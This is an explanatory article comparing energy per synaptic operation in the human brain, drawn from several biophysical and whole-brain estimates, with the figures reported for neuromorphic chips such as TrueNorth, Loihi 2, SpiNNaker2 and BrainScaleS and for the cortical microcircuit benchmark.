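# Energy per synaptic operation in neuromorphic chips compared with the brain

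## What is a synaptic operation, and how much energy does one use in the brain?

Neuromorphic chips run networks of artificial neurons that signal to one another with brief pulses, as neurons in the brain do. Their designers place memory close to the computing circuits to reduce the energy used to move data. The usual argument for this approach is that the brain runs on about 20 watts. Engineers often compare the chips with each other and with the brain by the energy used per synaptic operation. A common figure for the brain is 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation.

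A neuron sends an electrical pulse, called a spike, down its axon, an output fibre that branches and contacts thousands of other neurons. Each point of contact is a synapse. A spike arriving at a synapse pushes the receiving neuron's voltage slightly up or down, by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. If enough upward pushes arrive close together, the receiving neuron fires a spike too. One synaptic operation, or synaptic event, is the delivery of one spike through one synapse, so a single spike from a neuron with 10,000 outgoing synapses counts as 10,000 synaptic operations.

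The energies are small, so they are given in nanojoules (10⁻⁹ J), picojoules (10⁻¹² J) or femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ J). For example, 10⁻¹⁴ J is 10 femtojoules, or 0.01 picojoule.

Energy per synaptic operation is the energy a system uses over some period, divided by the number of spikes it delivers through synapses in that period. For a brain this comes to:

power ÷ (number of synapses × average spikes per second arriving at each)

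Calculating energy per synaptic operation involves choices about both the energy and the operations. The energy can be everything the system draws, or only the dynamic energy, meaning the extra used because an operation takes place. A chip also draws static power whether or not it is processing spikes, and a brain uses a lot of energy even when idling. Counting delivered spikes doesn't measure how much computing each delivery does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, treats one addition per delivered spike as the simplest model, but also cites an engineer who assumes at least 40 arithmetic operations just for the way the synapse's response unfolds over time. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, suggest that the brain's exact efficiency may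 stay unknown until someone establishes a biological unit of computation. Deliveries can be counted in a brain or a neuromorphic chip, but not in an ordinary supercomputer, because it contains no physical synapses, as *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) points out.

### The 10⁻¹⁴ joule estimate

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, reports a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, who led the development of the BrainScaleS neuromorphic machines. The bottom-up part of the calculation starts with ATP, a molecule that cells split to release about 10⁻¹⁹ J of energy. Transmission at one synapse takes about 10⁵ ATP molecules, or 10⁻¹⁴ J. An action potential (a spike) takes about 10⁹, or 10⁻¹⁰ J.

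The brain's 10¹¹ neurons, each firing once a second at 10⁻¹⁰ J per spike, use 10 W. Its 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving about one spike a second at 10⁻¹⁴ J per spike, use another 10 W. The total is 20 W, which is what the brain consumes.

The match is closer than it should be, because it leaves no energy for anything besides synaptic operations. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, cite estimates that housekeeping, such as replacing proteins and moving material along axons, takes between 25% and 50% of the total. Neurons also use energy to hold a resting voltage across their membranes, even when they are silent. The top-down half of Meier's calculation is therefore little more than an order-of-magnitude check, and the estimate depends mainly on the ATP count.

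That count looks like a rounded version of one in Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), which estimates the energy used for signalling in rodents. When a spike reaches a synapse, calcium enters the axon's ending and causes a vesicle, a small packet of the transmitter glutamate, to empty into the gap between the cells. The glutamate opens channels in the receiving neuron, and sodium flows in. Pumps must then push the sodium back out, using one ATP for every three ions, and the cells must take up the glutamate and repackage it. The BioNumbers entry *The sum of energy expended per vesicle of glutamate released* gives Attwell and Laughlin's total for all of this as 1.64 × 10⁵ ATP per vesicle. At Meier's 10⁻¹⁹ J per molecule, that is about 16 femtojoules.

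Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled the rodent energy budget up to the human cortex, where neurons are larger and make more synapses, about 17,500 each. Lennie assumed that half of the spikes arriving at a synapse fail to release transmitter. One spike then uses 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules in total, 3.3 times the rat figure. Carrying the spike through the neuron uses 9.2 × 10⁸ of these, close to Meier's 10⁹. The currents it sets off in the receiving neurons use 1.2 × 10⁹, and releasing and recycling transmitter uses 2.1 × 10⁸. Together, the last two amounts divided among 17,500 synapses come to about 8 × 10⁴ ATP, or 8 femtojoules, for each spike arriving at a synapse.

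Howarth and colleagues later lowered the estimate for action potentials in the rodent energy budget. During a spike, sodium flows in while potassium flows out, and where the two currents overlap they partly cancel, so the cell has to move more ions than the voltage change needs. The older budgets took the size of this waste from the squid giant axon, where sodium entry is four times the minimum. Later measurements in mammalian cortical neurons put it at 1.24 times. With this correction, action potentials fell from 47% of cortical signalling energy to 21%, and the receiving side of the synapse rose from 34% to 50% because the total had shrunk. Applied to Lennie's human neuron, the correction would lower the energy needed to carry a spike to about 3 × 10⁸ ATP, and Meier's 10 W for spikes would become roughly 3 W. Meier's 10⁻¹⁴ J for a synapse would stay the same, because the revision did not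 change the energy used per synaptic transmission.

### Dividing the brain's power by its synaptic events

The other way to estimate the energy per synaptic operation is to divide the power of the whole brain by the number of synaptic operations per second, without modelling the biophysics. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, does this with 20 W, a mean rate of 0.7 spikes per second and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. This gives 3.5 to 35 tera-operations per second per watt. A watt is a joule per second, so the inverse is about 290 to 29 femtojoules per operation. Even the lower end is nearly three times Meier's figure.

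Carlsmith uses the same range of synapse counts but also varies the firing rate, from 0.1 to 1 per second, and gets 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. Carlsmith used this rate to estimate computing power and did not convert it to energy. Dividing 20 W by it gives 20 to 2,000 femtojoules per spike through a synapse.

An older estimate, from Merkle's *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), is much lower, at 5 femtojoules per synaptic operation. Many axons have an insulating sheath of myelin with gaps about a millimetre apart, and a spike jumps from gap to gap. Merkle treated each gap and the stretch after it as a capacitor of 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads charged to 0.11 volts, which stores ½CV², or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ J. A brain with 10 W available for useful work could power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ such jumps a second. Merkle then estimated the number of jumps per synapse.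 A person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, which is time for at most 100 synapses in a row, while the signal travels perhaps 100 millimetres. That makes one synapse per millimetre, or about one per jump, so a synaptic operation uses about as much energy as a jump.

Merkle's calculation counts only the synapses along a single path, but a spike travels down all the branches at once. Lennie's average neuron has 100 mm of axon within the cortex and 17,500 synapses, or 175 synapses per millimetre. Those branches also lack myelin, and on Lennie's figures a spike uses about 800 femtojoules per millimetre in them, about 160 times Merkle's amount. The two errors nearly cancel, and the axon uses about 4.5 femtojoules per synapse. Merkle's answer is therefore close to a modern one, though partly by luck, and it includes only the energy needed to get the spike to the synapse, not the energy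 for the transmission that follows.

Lennie's figures also allow a self-consistent estimate based on total power. The human cortex has about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons and uses 44% of the brain's energy, or 8.8 W. Lennie calculated that the energy available for spikes supports an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. At 17,500 synapses per neuron, that is about 5 × 10¹³ synaptic events per second. Dividing 8.8 W by this rate gives about 165 femtojoules per event.

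| Estimate | Energy counted | Synaptic events per second | Femtojoules per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10 W, all treated as moving spikes along axons | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 |
| Lennie, synapse only | Transmission, per spike arriving | not needed | 8 |
| Meier, in Sandberg | 10 W of the brain's 20 W | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| Attwell and Laughlin | Transmission, per vesicle released | not needed | 16 |
| Olin-Ammentorp | Whole brain, 20 W | 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ | 29 to 290 |
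| Lennie, whole cortex | Whole cortex, 8.8 W | 5 × 10¹³ | 165 |
| 20 W over Carlsmith's event rates | Whole brain, 20 W | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 20 to 2,000 |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Most of the gap between the low and high figures comes from which energy uses are counted in the numerator. In Lennie's budget, spikes and the processes they trigger account for only about 15% of the cortex's energy. Maintaining resting voltages in neurons and their supporting cells takes 38%, and the remainder goes to functions unrelated to signalling. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reports a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, who concluded that the brain uses just 5% more energy during effortful tasks than at rest.

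A system that draws a large amount of fixed power has no single energy per operation, because that power is spread over more operations as they become more frequent. Lennie calculated that a tenfold rise in firing rate would somewhat more than double the cortex's energy use. The energy per synaptic event would then fall to a little over a fifth of its earlier value, even though the synapses themselves had not changed. The same effect occurs in chips that draw static power.

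Firing rates are therefore the most important assumption behind the whole-brain figures, and they are poorly known. Recordings from living animals mostly fall between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, according to Carlsmith, and electrodes tend to pick up the more active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. Quanta Magazine gives an average of 4 spikes per second, and Howarth and colleagues use the same rate for the rat, but that seems too high for the human cortex. Lennie calculates that at an average of 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Using the lower estimate of energy per action potential raises that limit by only about 40%. Even with assumptions chosen to keep the energy per spike low, Lennie's sustainable rate is 0.94 spikes per second.

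The uncertain number of synapses widens the range of energy estimates by another factor of up to ten. Synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay shortly after death, so estimates for the whole brain run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The low end seems doubtful, since the density Lennie used implies about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ in the cortex alone. The highest energy estimate, 2,000 femtojoules, looks improbable because it requires both that low count and the lowest firing rate.

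The energy per synaptic operation also depends on which events are counted. Attwell and Laughlin's 16 femtojoules is the energy per vesicle released, and many arriving spikes release none. If half of them release a vesicle, as Lennie assumes, the energy per arriving spike is 8 femtojoules. At the 20% that Quanta Magazine reports, it is about 3, not far from the 2 femtojoules that the chip maker Intel uses for biology. An estimate that divides the whole brain's 20 W among its synaptic events is instead higher per release than per arriving spike, because there are fewer releases. Chips deliver their spikes reliably and their makers count deliveries, so arriving spikes are the better match. This counts failed transmissions as operations, which some might dispute, but the brain's circuits work with those failures included, and a model that delivered every spike at full strength would be a different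 network.

How much of the brain's energy goes to computing rather than carrying signals depends on which processes count as computing. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication Consumes 35 Times More Energy than Computation in the Human Cortex*, estimate that computation in the cortex uses 0.1 W and long-distance communication uses 3.5 W, counting both action potentials and transmitter release as communication. Lennie, by contrast, attributes about half the energy of a spike to currents in the receiving neurons. Part of the disagreement is probably due to what each estimate includes, since Lennie's energy per spike omits the myelinated axons that leave the cortex and return to it, as well as the energy used to maintain resting voltages. On either account, a figure for the synapse alone leaves out much of the energy needed to get a spike there, and chips also use energy to route spikes between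 neurons.

Under reasonable assumptions, transmission at the synapse alone uses 3 to 16 femtojoules per arriving spike, and Meier's 10 is a good round number. This figure should be compared with the dynamic energy of a chip's synapse circuits. A chip's total power also includes leakage and the power that clocks and memory draw when no spike is passing, so it should be compared with the brain's total power, including upkeep. On that basis, the brain uses roughly 30 to 300 femtojoules (0.03 to 0.3 picojoules) per synaptic operation.

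## How much energy do neuromorphic chips report per synaptic operation?

The chips in the table below use between 1.5 picojoules and about 19 nanojoules per synaptic operation. Even the lowest figure is 150 times the 0.01 picojoules (10⁻¹⁴ J) that Meier calculated for transmission at a biological synapse.

Many of the figures below come from a comparison in *Dynamic Power Management for Neuromorphic Many-Core Systems* (Höppner, Vogginger and colleagues, 2019), which gives total energy per event for some systems and incremental energy for others. Incremental energy is only the dynamic energy of one more synaptic event, so it excludes the energy used to update neurons. The comparison uses the best published result for each system, and those results come from different networks, so small differences between rows mean little.

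| Chip | Year | Process | Neurons per chip | Synapses per chip | Energy per event | What the figure covers | Multiple of 10⁻¹⁴ J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 2014 | 28 nm | 1 million | 256 million | 26 pJ | Total | 2,600 |
| Loihi | 2018 | 14 nm | 131,072 | 128 million | 23.6 pJ | Incremental | 2,400 |
| Tianjic | 2019 | – | – | – | 1.5 pJ | Unclear | 150 |
| Loihi 2 | 2021 | Intel 4 | 1 million | 120 million | 6.8 pJ | Maximum power of the Hala Point system ÷ its peak event rate | 680 |
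| Darwin3 | 2023 | – | 2.35 million | about 100 million | 5.5 pJ | Probably incremental | 550 |
| SpiNNaker | 2013 | 130 nm | 16,000 | Depends on memory | 19.3 nJ | Total | 1.9 million |
| SpiNNaker2 | 2026 | 22 nm | 150,000 | Depends on memory | about 0.7 nJ | Chip power with all cores busy ÷ peak event rate | 70,000 |
| Neurogrid | 2014 | 180 nm | 65,000 | – | 119 or 941 pJ | Total; sources differ | 12,000 or 94,000 |
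| BrainScaleS | 2017 | 180 nm | – | – | 100 pJ | Total, running faster than biology | 10,000 |

The process is the manufacturing generation. Processes with smaller numbers generally have smaller transistors that use less energy each time they switch. Intel 4 is a later generation than Intel's 14 nm.

### Digital chips with dedicated circuits

IBM's TrueNorth has 4,096 small cores, each with 256 neurons and about 256 synapses per neuron. The chip has no clock and responds to spikes as they arrive (Modha 2014, *Breaking News*). It draws about 70 milliwatts, which at 26 pJ per synaptic event supports 2.7 billion events a second, or about ten per synapse each second. Synapses in the brain receive closer to one spike a second, so the 26 pJ figure spreads the chip's static power over more events than a brain-like network would produce.

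Modha also planned a rack of 4,096 TrueNorth chips that would draw about 4 kW. At 70 milliwatts each, the chips would account for about 290 W. The rest presumably allowed for circuit boards, power supplies, communication and heavier workloads, none of which the 26 pJ figure includes.

Intel's Loihi has 128 cores with up to 1,024 neurons each. *Loihi Architecture overview* (Davies, 2019) explains how the cores work. When a neuron fires, its core sends a message to every core that contains one of its targets. The receiving core looks up the sender's synapses, reads their strengths and delays from memory, and adds each strength to a running total for the target neuron. Once per time step, the core uses these totals to update its neurons' voltages, and any neuron that crosses its threshold fires. A synaptic operation on Loihi is therefore essentially a memory lookup and an addition. *Advancing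 Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (Davies, Wild and colleagues, 2021) adds that the circuits have no clock, so they don't waste power on one when idle.

Höppner and colleagues list 23.6 pJ per synaptic event for Loihi, taken from Intel's 2018 description of the chip, but this is only the incremental energy of the event. They also list 52 pJ for updating a neuron, which the chip does every millisecond whether or not any spikes arrive. If a neuron has 1,000 synapses and each receives one spike a second, the neuron uses about 24 nJ a second on synaptic events and 52 nJ a second on updates. The total is about 76 pJ per event, roughly three times the incremental figure, excluding static power.

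Loihi can hold 128 million synapses only if each takes up a single bit, because its cores have 128 kilobytes of synaptic memory each, or about 134 million bits in all. With 8-bit strengths, it could hold at most 17 million. Each neuron in the example above would then have fewer synapses, and updates would account for an even larger share of the energy.

Davies's 2019 slides also contain a comparison much more favourable to silicon, with about 4 pJ per synaptic operation in silicon and about 2 femtojoules in nature, a ratio of 2,000. Davies does not explain in the slides why 4 pJ is so far below Loihi's 23.6 pJ, but the silicon column probably describes what silicon circuits can do in general, not what a working Loihi chip uses. It lists a density of 5,000 neurons per square millimetre, compared with about 2,500 per square millimetre in a Loihi core, and bases the area of a synapse on about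 five bits of memory, with no allowance for the surrounding circuits. Dividing Loihi's 23.6 pJ by the same 2 femtojoules gives a ratio of about 12,000.

The lowest figure in the table is for Tianjic, a Chinese chip that runs both spiking and conventional neural networks. Höppner, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *The SpiNNaker 2 Processing Element Architecture for Hybrid Digital Neuromorphic Computing*, cite 649 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, which is 1.5 pJ per operation. They don't say what network the chip was running or which parts of its power consumption the figure includes, so the figure is weak evidence that Tianjic is 15 times as efficient as Loihi.

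### Loihi 2 and Hala Point

Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* gives no energy per synaptic operation for Loihi 2, but reports that these operations are up to five times faster than on Loihi. Loihi's spikes are normally all-or-nothing, but a Loihi 2 spike can carry a number, which the chip multiplies by the strength of each synapse the spike reaches. A synaptic operation can then be a multiply-accumulate (one multiplication followed by one addition), the basic operation of conventional neural networks. Loihi 2 also fits about eight times as many neurons as Loihi on a chip half the size, which Intel attributes to a newer manufacturing process and more flexible use of memory.

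Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, makes a rough estimate possible. Intel says it has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, draws at most 2,600 W, and can process more than 380 trillion synapses a second. Dividing the power by the rate gives:

2,600 W ÷ (3.8 × 10¹⁴ events per second) ≈ 6.8 × 10⁻¹² J, or 6.8 pJ per event

This figure includes static power and the system's about 2,300 conventional processors, so it is fairer to compare it with the whole brain's 0.03 to 0.3 pJ. On that basis, Hala Point uses roughly 20 to 230 times as much energy per event as the brain.

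The estimate assumes that the system draws its maximum power at its peak rate. If it draws less, the true figure at that rate is lower. But the peak rate is about 3,000 events per synapse per second, far above anything in the brain. At one event per synapse per second, Hala Point would process 128 billion events a second. If it drew even a tenth of its maximum power, each event would use about 2 nanojoules.

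Intel also reports 15 trillion operations per second per watt for conventional neural networks, or 67 femtojoules per operation, but most of the operations counted never take place. Intel's test network had 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons, with nine in ten connections removed. Its neurons send a message only when their value has changed enough, and about 10% were active at a time. The hardware therefore performs only about one in a hundred of the multiplications that a full network of the same size would need. Hala Point is level with the brain only if the skipped operations are counted.

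Intel's figure appears to count all hundred operations. The company gives Hala Point's top speed on such networks as 20 quadrillion operations per second, which is 53 times the number of synapses it can process per second. If each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, the ratio is still 26. If only one in a hundred counted operations really happens, each one that does uses about 6.7 pJ, or 13 pJ if a multiplication and an addition count separately. The 6.7 pJ figure agrees well with the 6.8 pJ from peak power. Skipping unnecessary work saves energy on that kind of network, but it does not reduce the energy used by each synaptic operation.

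In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China unveiled Darwin Monkey, a system with more neurons than Hala Point. It has 960 Darwin3 chips, more than 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses, and draws about 2,000 W, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). Live Science gives a maximum of 2.35 million neurons per chip. The system's power can't be converted into energy per event without an event rate, but *Darwin3* (2023), the paper that introduced the chip, reports 5.47 pJ per event. *Darwin3* splits the chip's power into idle power, the power of switching on the cores, a fixed amount per neuron and a fixed amount per synaptic event. The 5.47 pJ seems to be the last of these, which would make it an incremental figure like Loihi's.

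Comparing these systems with animals by neuron count alone is misleading because it ignores the number of synapses per neuron. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, compared with Lennie's figure of 17,500 for the human cortex. Intel likens Hala Point to an owl's brain, but also says it did not design the system to model brains.

### Programmable processors

The SpiNNaker machines simulate neurons and synapses in software on ordinary processor cores, like those in phones and small devices. Researchers can change the neuron model by rewriting a program, but every synaptic event takes many instructions. Höppner and colleagues estimated in 2019 that this flexible approach uses roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as dedicated circuits.

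The first SpiNNaker chip uses a calculated 8 nanojoules of incremental energy per event. The figure rises to 13.3 nanojoules with everything the processor cores use, and to 19.3 with the rest of the circuit board as well. The chip is old, built on a 130 nm process, and it keeps synapse strengths in a separate memory chip, so the cores have to fetch them each time a spike arrives.

Höppner and colleagues built a 28 nm prototype of its successor that adjusts each core's voltage and speed every millisecond, according to how many spikes are waiting. The energy of a computation rises with roughly the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from 1.0 to 0.7 volts halved the incremental energy per synaptic event, from 0.90 to 0.45 nanojoules. On the busiest test network, the cores used a total of 1.5 nanojoules per event. About 60% of this went to keeping the cores running, 7% to updating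 neurons and 32% to synaptic events. On a network with far fewer spikes, synaptic events took only 4% of the power, and the total rose to 39 nanojoules per event.

A later test chip, made with a 22 nm process, lowered the incremental energy to 0.20 nanojoules (200 pJ). Höppner, Yan and colleagues also got as low as 10 pJ on this chip, excluding baseline power, for a network whose connections follow a regular pattern. The pattern lets the chip replace a large table of synapses with a much smaller calculation, which it runs on a block of multiply-accumulate circuits. The 10 pJ comes from dividing the energy by the number of synaptic events that the full table would have required, so, like Intel's 15 trillion operations, it partly reflects work that the hardware avoided. Dividing by the operations that the chip actually performed gives about 20 pJ in the larger cases.

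*The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished chip, which has 152 cores and can simulate more than 150,000 neurons. It does not report an energy per synaptic event, but its measurements allow an estimate. At 300 MHz, each core can handle up to 12 million events a second, and the whole chip about 1.8 billion. The chip drew 1.25 W with all cores running a standard processor test at the same clock speed. If spiking networks draw similar power, each event uses about 0.7 nanojoules. The figure for the first SpiNNaker is nearly 30 times higher, but it includes the circuit board and external memory, so the comparison favors the new chip.

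The largest SpiNNaker2 machine, at TU Dresden, has about 35,000 chips and 5 million cores. At 150,000 neurons per chip, it could in principle simulate about 5 billion neurons, more than twice as many as Darwin Monkey. Scholze and colleagues say the software for using the whole machine is still in development.

### Analog and mixed-signal chips

Digital chips calculate a neuron's voltage as a number. In an analog chip, the neuron is a small circuit whose voltage rises and falls as current flows in and out. Neurogrid runs its transistors below their normal switching voltage, where the currents are tiny. Mixed-signal designs, such as BrainScaleS, combine analog neurons and synapses with digital communication.

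Analog synapse circuits can use very little energy. Höppner and colleagues list 0.077 pJ of incremental energy per event for ROLLS, an analog research chip, which is only about eight times Meier's figure for a biological synapse. But the circuits around a synapse use far more energy than the synapse itself. For cxQuad, a mixed-signal chip, Höppner and colleagues list 0.134 pJ of incremental energy and 46 pJ in total, about 340 times as much. Titan, at 18 pJ, is the only analog or mixed-signal chip in their comparison that uses less total energy per event than TrueNorth, and its figure assumes that it runs much faster than biology. The other analog and mixed-signal chips all use older manufacturing processes than TrueNorth.

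Neurogrid's figure is particularly uncertain. Höppner and colleagues give 119 pJ per event, while *An Accelerated LIF Neuronal Network Array* (2018) gives 941 pJ, which it describes as measured on an implemented network. Höppner and colleagues chose the most efficient result they could find for each system, which may explain some of the difference. The higher figure is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

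BrainScaleS runs its neurons faster than biological ones, which lowers the energy per event by spreading the chip's constant power draw over more events. Höppner and colleagues' calculation for Titan illustrates the effect. They assume that 128 inputs each fire 1,000 times a second and reach 64 targets, which makes about 8 million events a second at biological speed. Running the chip 100 times faster at 15 milliwatts then gives the 18 pJ per event. At biological speed and the same power, it would be 1.8 nanojoules. BrainScaleS's 100 pJ therefore applies only to accelerated operation, and a robot that has to react in real time could not benefit from most of the speed-up.

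*An Accelerated LIF Neuronal Network Array* reports an upper bound of 790 pJ for each spike a neuron sends out on a BrainScaleS-2 prototype. If each spike reached 100 synapses, this would be at most about 8 pJ per synaptic event. The prototype's designers expected the energy per spike to fall in a full-sized chip with more neurons and synapses.

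## Why do the reported figures disagree, and what happens when machines run the same network?

A chip's energy per synaptic operation depends on how busy it is. If every event uses the same dynamic energy, the total per event is:

energy per event = static power ÷ events per second + dynamic energy per event

The same chip can therefore have several correct figures that differ by a factor of ten or more.

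### TrueNorth's three figures

TrueNorth's figure of 26 pJ is its power, 70 milliwatts, divided by 2.7 billion events a second. That rate matches a network in which each of the chip's roughly one million neurons fires 20 times a second through 128 active synapses. Modha's *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014) gives 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, or 22 pJ each. A community hardware guide, neural-loop's *TrueNorth*, gives 400 billion per second per watt, or 2.5 pJ each, and a top speed of 58 billion operations a second.

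The formula can account for all three figures. At 70 milliwatts, Modha's figure implies 3.2 billion events a second. At 2.5 pJ each, 58 billion events a second would need 145 milliwatts, about twice the power for 18 times as many events. Fitting the formula to these two points gives a dynamic energy of about 1.4 pJ per event and a static power of about 66 milliwatts. With those values, the formula gives 26 pJ per event at 2.7 billion events a second.

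This rough fit assumes that the chip ran at the same voltage each time, and it counts routine neuron updates as static power. But Merolla, Arthur and Alvarez-Icaza, who introduced the chip in *Science*, report that it drew 63 milliwatts while processing video, which also suggests that most of its power is fixed.

TrueNorth would look much less efficient at the brain's firing rates. If each of its 256 million synapses received one spike a second, it would use about 260 picojoules per event. At 0.16 spikes a second, the rate Lennie calculated for the human cortex, it would use about 1,600 picojoules. That is roughly 10,000 times the 0.165 picojoules the cortex uses at the same rate. Both figures include upkeep.

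### Other reasons the figures differ

Some figures cover only a chip, while others cover everything plugged into the wall. Van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, measured a SpiNNaker system at the wall socket and found that the network switch, cooling and power supply accounted for half of its power. The point of measurement can also vary within a study. Simula, Pastorelli and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time cortical simulations*, measured Intel servers at the mains but a single low-power ARM board after its power supply, so only the servers' figures include the losses from converting mains power.

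The energy per event also depends on the network. SpiNNaker's designers assumed about 1,000 synapses per neuron and one update per millisecond, and on networks like that the machine used around 20 nanojoules per event in total. A realistic piece of cortex has closer to 10,000 synapses per neuron, and its fast synaptic currents require an update every 0.1 milliseconds. Van Albada and colleagues estimated the effect on the workload of one SpiNNaker core. Under the original assumptions, a core spends about 20,000 clock cycles per simulated millisecond updating neurons and 180,000 processing synapses. With ten times as many updates and synapses, the total rises from 200,000 cycles to 2 million. The core has only 200,000 cycles in a real millisecond, so the simulation has to run at least ten times slower than biology, and the machine draws static power the whole time.

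More complex neuron models need more computation for each update. Learning adds computation too, because the chip has to change synapse strengths as well as read them. With SpiNNaker's 2018 software, even a simple learning rule cut both the number of neurons a core could handle and the rate of spikes each neuron could receive by a factor of seven, according to van Albada and colleagues.

Chips also store synapse strengths with different precision. SpiNNaker uses 16 bits per strength, while NEST, a widely used program for simulating spiking networks on ordinary computers, uses 64. Lower precision means less data to store and move, but a network may not work properly if its strengths are stored too coarsely.

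Researchers have compared SpiNNaker chips, made on a 130 nm process, with graphics processors made on a 12 nm process, so a poor result for SpiNNaker may be due to its older manufacturing process rather than its design.

### Energy figures that nobody measured

Many papers on spiking networks calculate energy by counting operations. Delimpasis, Moraiti and colleagues (2026), in *NAVIR*, describe this as a standard method and use it for a lip-reading network. They multiply the number of connections the network would process by the fraction of neurons that fire, and then by 0.9 pJ, the estimated energy of one addition on a 45 nm chip. For a conventional network, they use 3.7 pJ per multiply-accumulate and assume that every connection is active. By this calculation, the spiking version is 13 times more efficient, using 0.31 millijoules per sentence.

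As Delimpasis and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves out memory access. Fetching a synapse's strength often uses more energy than adding it.

The network was also measured on a real neuromorphic chip, BrainChip's AKD1000, attached to a Raspberry Pi computer. Each inference (one run of the network) used about 59 millijoules (0.0165 milliwatt-hours) more than the idle system. This is nearly 190 times the calculated figure, although it includes work done by the Raspberry Pi. With idle power included, the system used about 380 millijoules per inference. The chip still used about a fifth as much energy above idle as the Raspberry Pi's own processor running the same model. On a larger model that combined video and sound, the chip had no advantage, because the software split the model into many pieces that the chip had to load in turn.

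An operation count can help compare two versions of a network, but it is a poor estimate of the energy either would use on real hardware.

### The cortical microcircuit benchmark

Running the same network on different machines removes many of these differences. The most common choice is Potjans and Diesmann's model of the cortex beneath about one square millimetre of surface, with 77,169 neurons and 3 × 10⁸ synapses. Its simple neurons gradually leak charge between inputs. They fire about 3.2 times a second on average and have about 3,880 outgoing synapses each, which makes nearly a billion synaptic events per simulated second.

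Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) trace the benchmark's history in *Constructive community race*. When the model appeared in 2014, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. Competition between research groups has since made simulations much faster than real time and lowered the energy per event more than a hundredfold. A simulation counts only if it reproduces the firing rates, irregularity and correlations of a reference run, because a machine could otherwise save energy by computing less accurately.

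The table gives each machine's real-time factor, which is computing time divided by simulated time. A value below 1 means faster than biology.

| Hardware | Year | Real-time factor | Nanojoules per event | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 2018 | 20 | 5,900 | Whole system at the wall socket |
| Intel processors, 3 servers | 2018 | 4.6 | 5,800 | Servers and network switch |
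| SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 2019 | 1 | 601 | Whole system at the wall socket |
| AMD processors, 2 servers | 2021 | 0.53 | 480 | Servers |
| AMD processors, 1 server | 2021 | 0.67 | 330 | Server |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics processor | 2023 | 0.27 | 74 | Whole workstation |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 2023 | 0.05 | 48 | Boards, including memory |
| One Agilex 7 FPGA | 2024 | 0.79 | 21 or 9 | The 9 covers the FPGA's logic alone |
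| Graphcore, 4 processors | 2026 | 0.044 | 13 | The four processors alone |

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

Later papers disagree about the 2018 results. Senk and colleagues list 4,400 nanojoules per synaptic event for SpiNNaker, but van Albada and colleagues reported 5,900. The power measurements from van Albada and colleagues support the higher figure, because 277 W for 200 seconds, divided by about 9.4 billion events, is 5,900 nanojoules per event. The 4,400 may have been NEST's figure, listed for SpiNNaker by mistake. NEST used 4,400 nanojoules per event at its most efficient setting, counting only the servers. Including the network switch, which the simulation needed, raises NEST's best result to 5,800.

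*Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) lists 9,350 nanojoules per event for NEST's fastest run in 2018, while Senk and colleagues list 9,940. The switch also explains this difference, since it draws up to 226 W, which adds about 600 nanojoules per event over a 25-second run.

SpiNNaker's improvement between 2018 and 2019 came from software, not new chips. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, divided the work differently, with some cores processing incoming spikes and others updating neurons. The system drew about 550 W, twice as much as before, but finished 20 times sooner. To keep up, it discarded 1% to 3% of synaptic events, which had little effect on the network's overall behaviour.

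Over 12 hours, the system used 4.93 kilowatt-hours with its boards switched on but idle and 6.59 while running the network, so about three quarters of the energy still went to keeping the machine on. Subtracting the idle energy leaves about 150 nanojoules per event, nearly 20 times the 8 nanojoules of incremental energy from earlier tests.

Researchers had hoped SpiNNaker would use less energy per synaptic operation. *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* (2018) suggested that better software might bring it close to 110 nanojoules. Van Albada and colleagues thought 30 was possible if the network fitted on half a board. In the 2019 run, the network took up 6.6 boards, and the software reserved 12.

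Conventional processors improved just as quickly. Kurth and colleagues ran the network on a single 128-core server, which used 330 nanojoules per synaptic event, a little over half of SpiNNaker's figure, and stored every synapse at full precision. Adding a second server sped up the simulation but raised the energy to 480 nanojoules per event, because the extra power outweighed the time saved.

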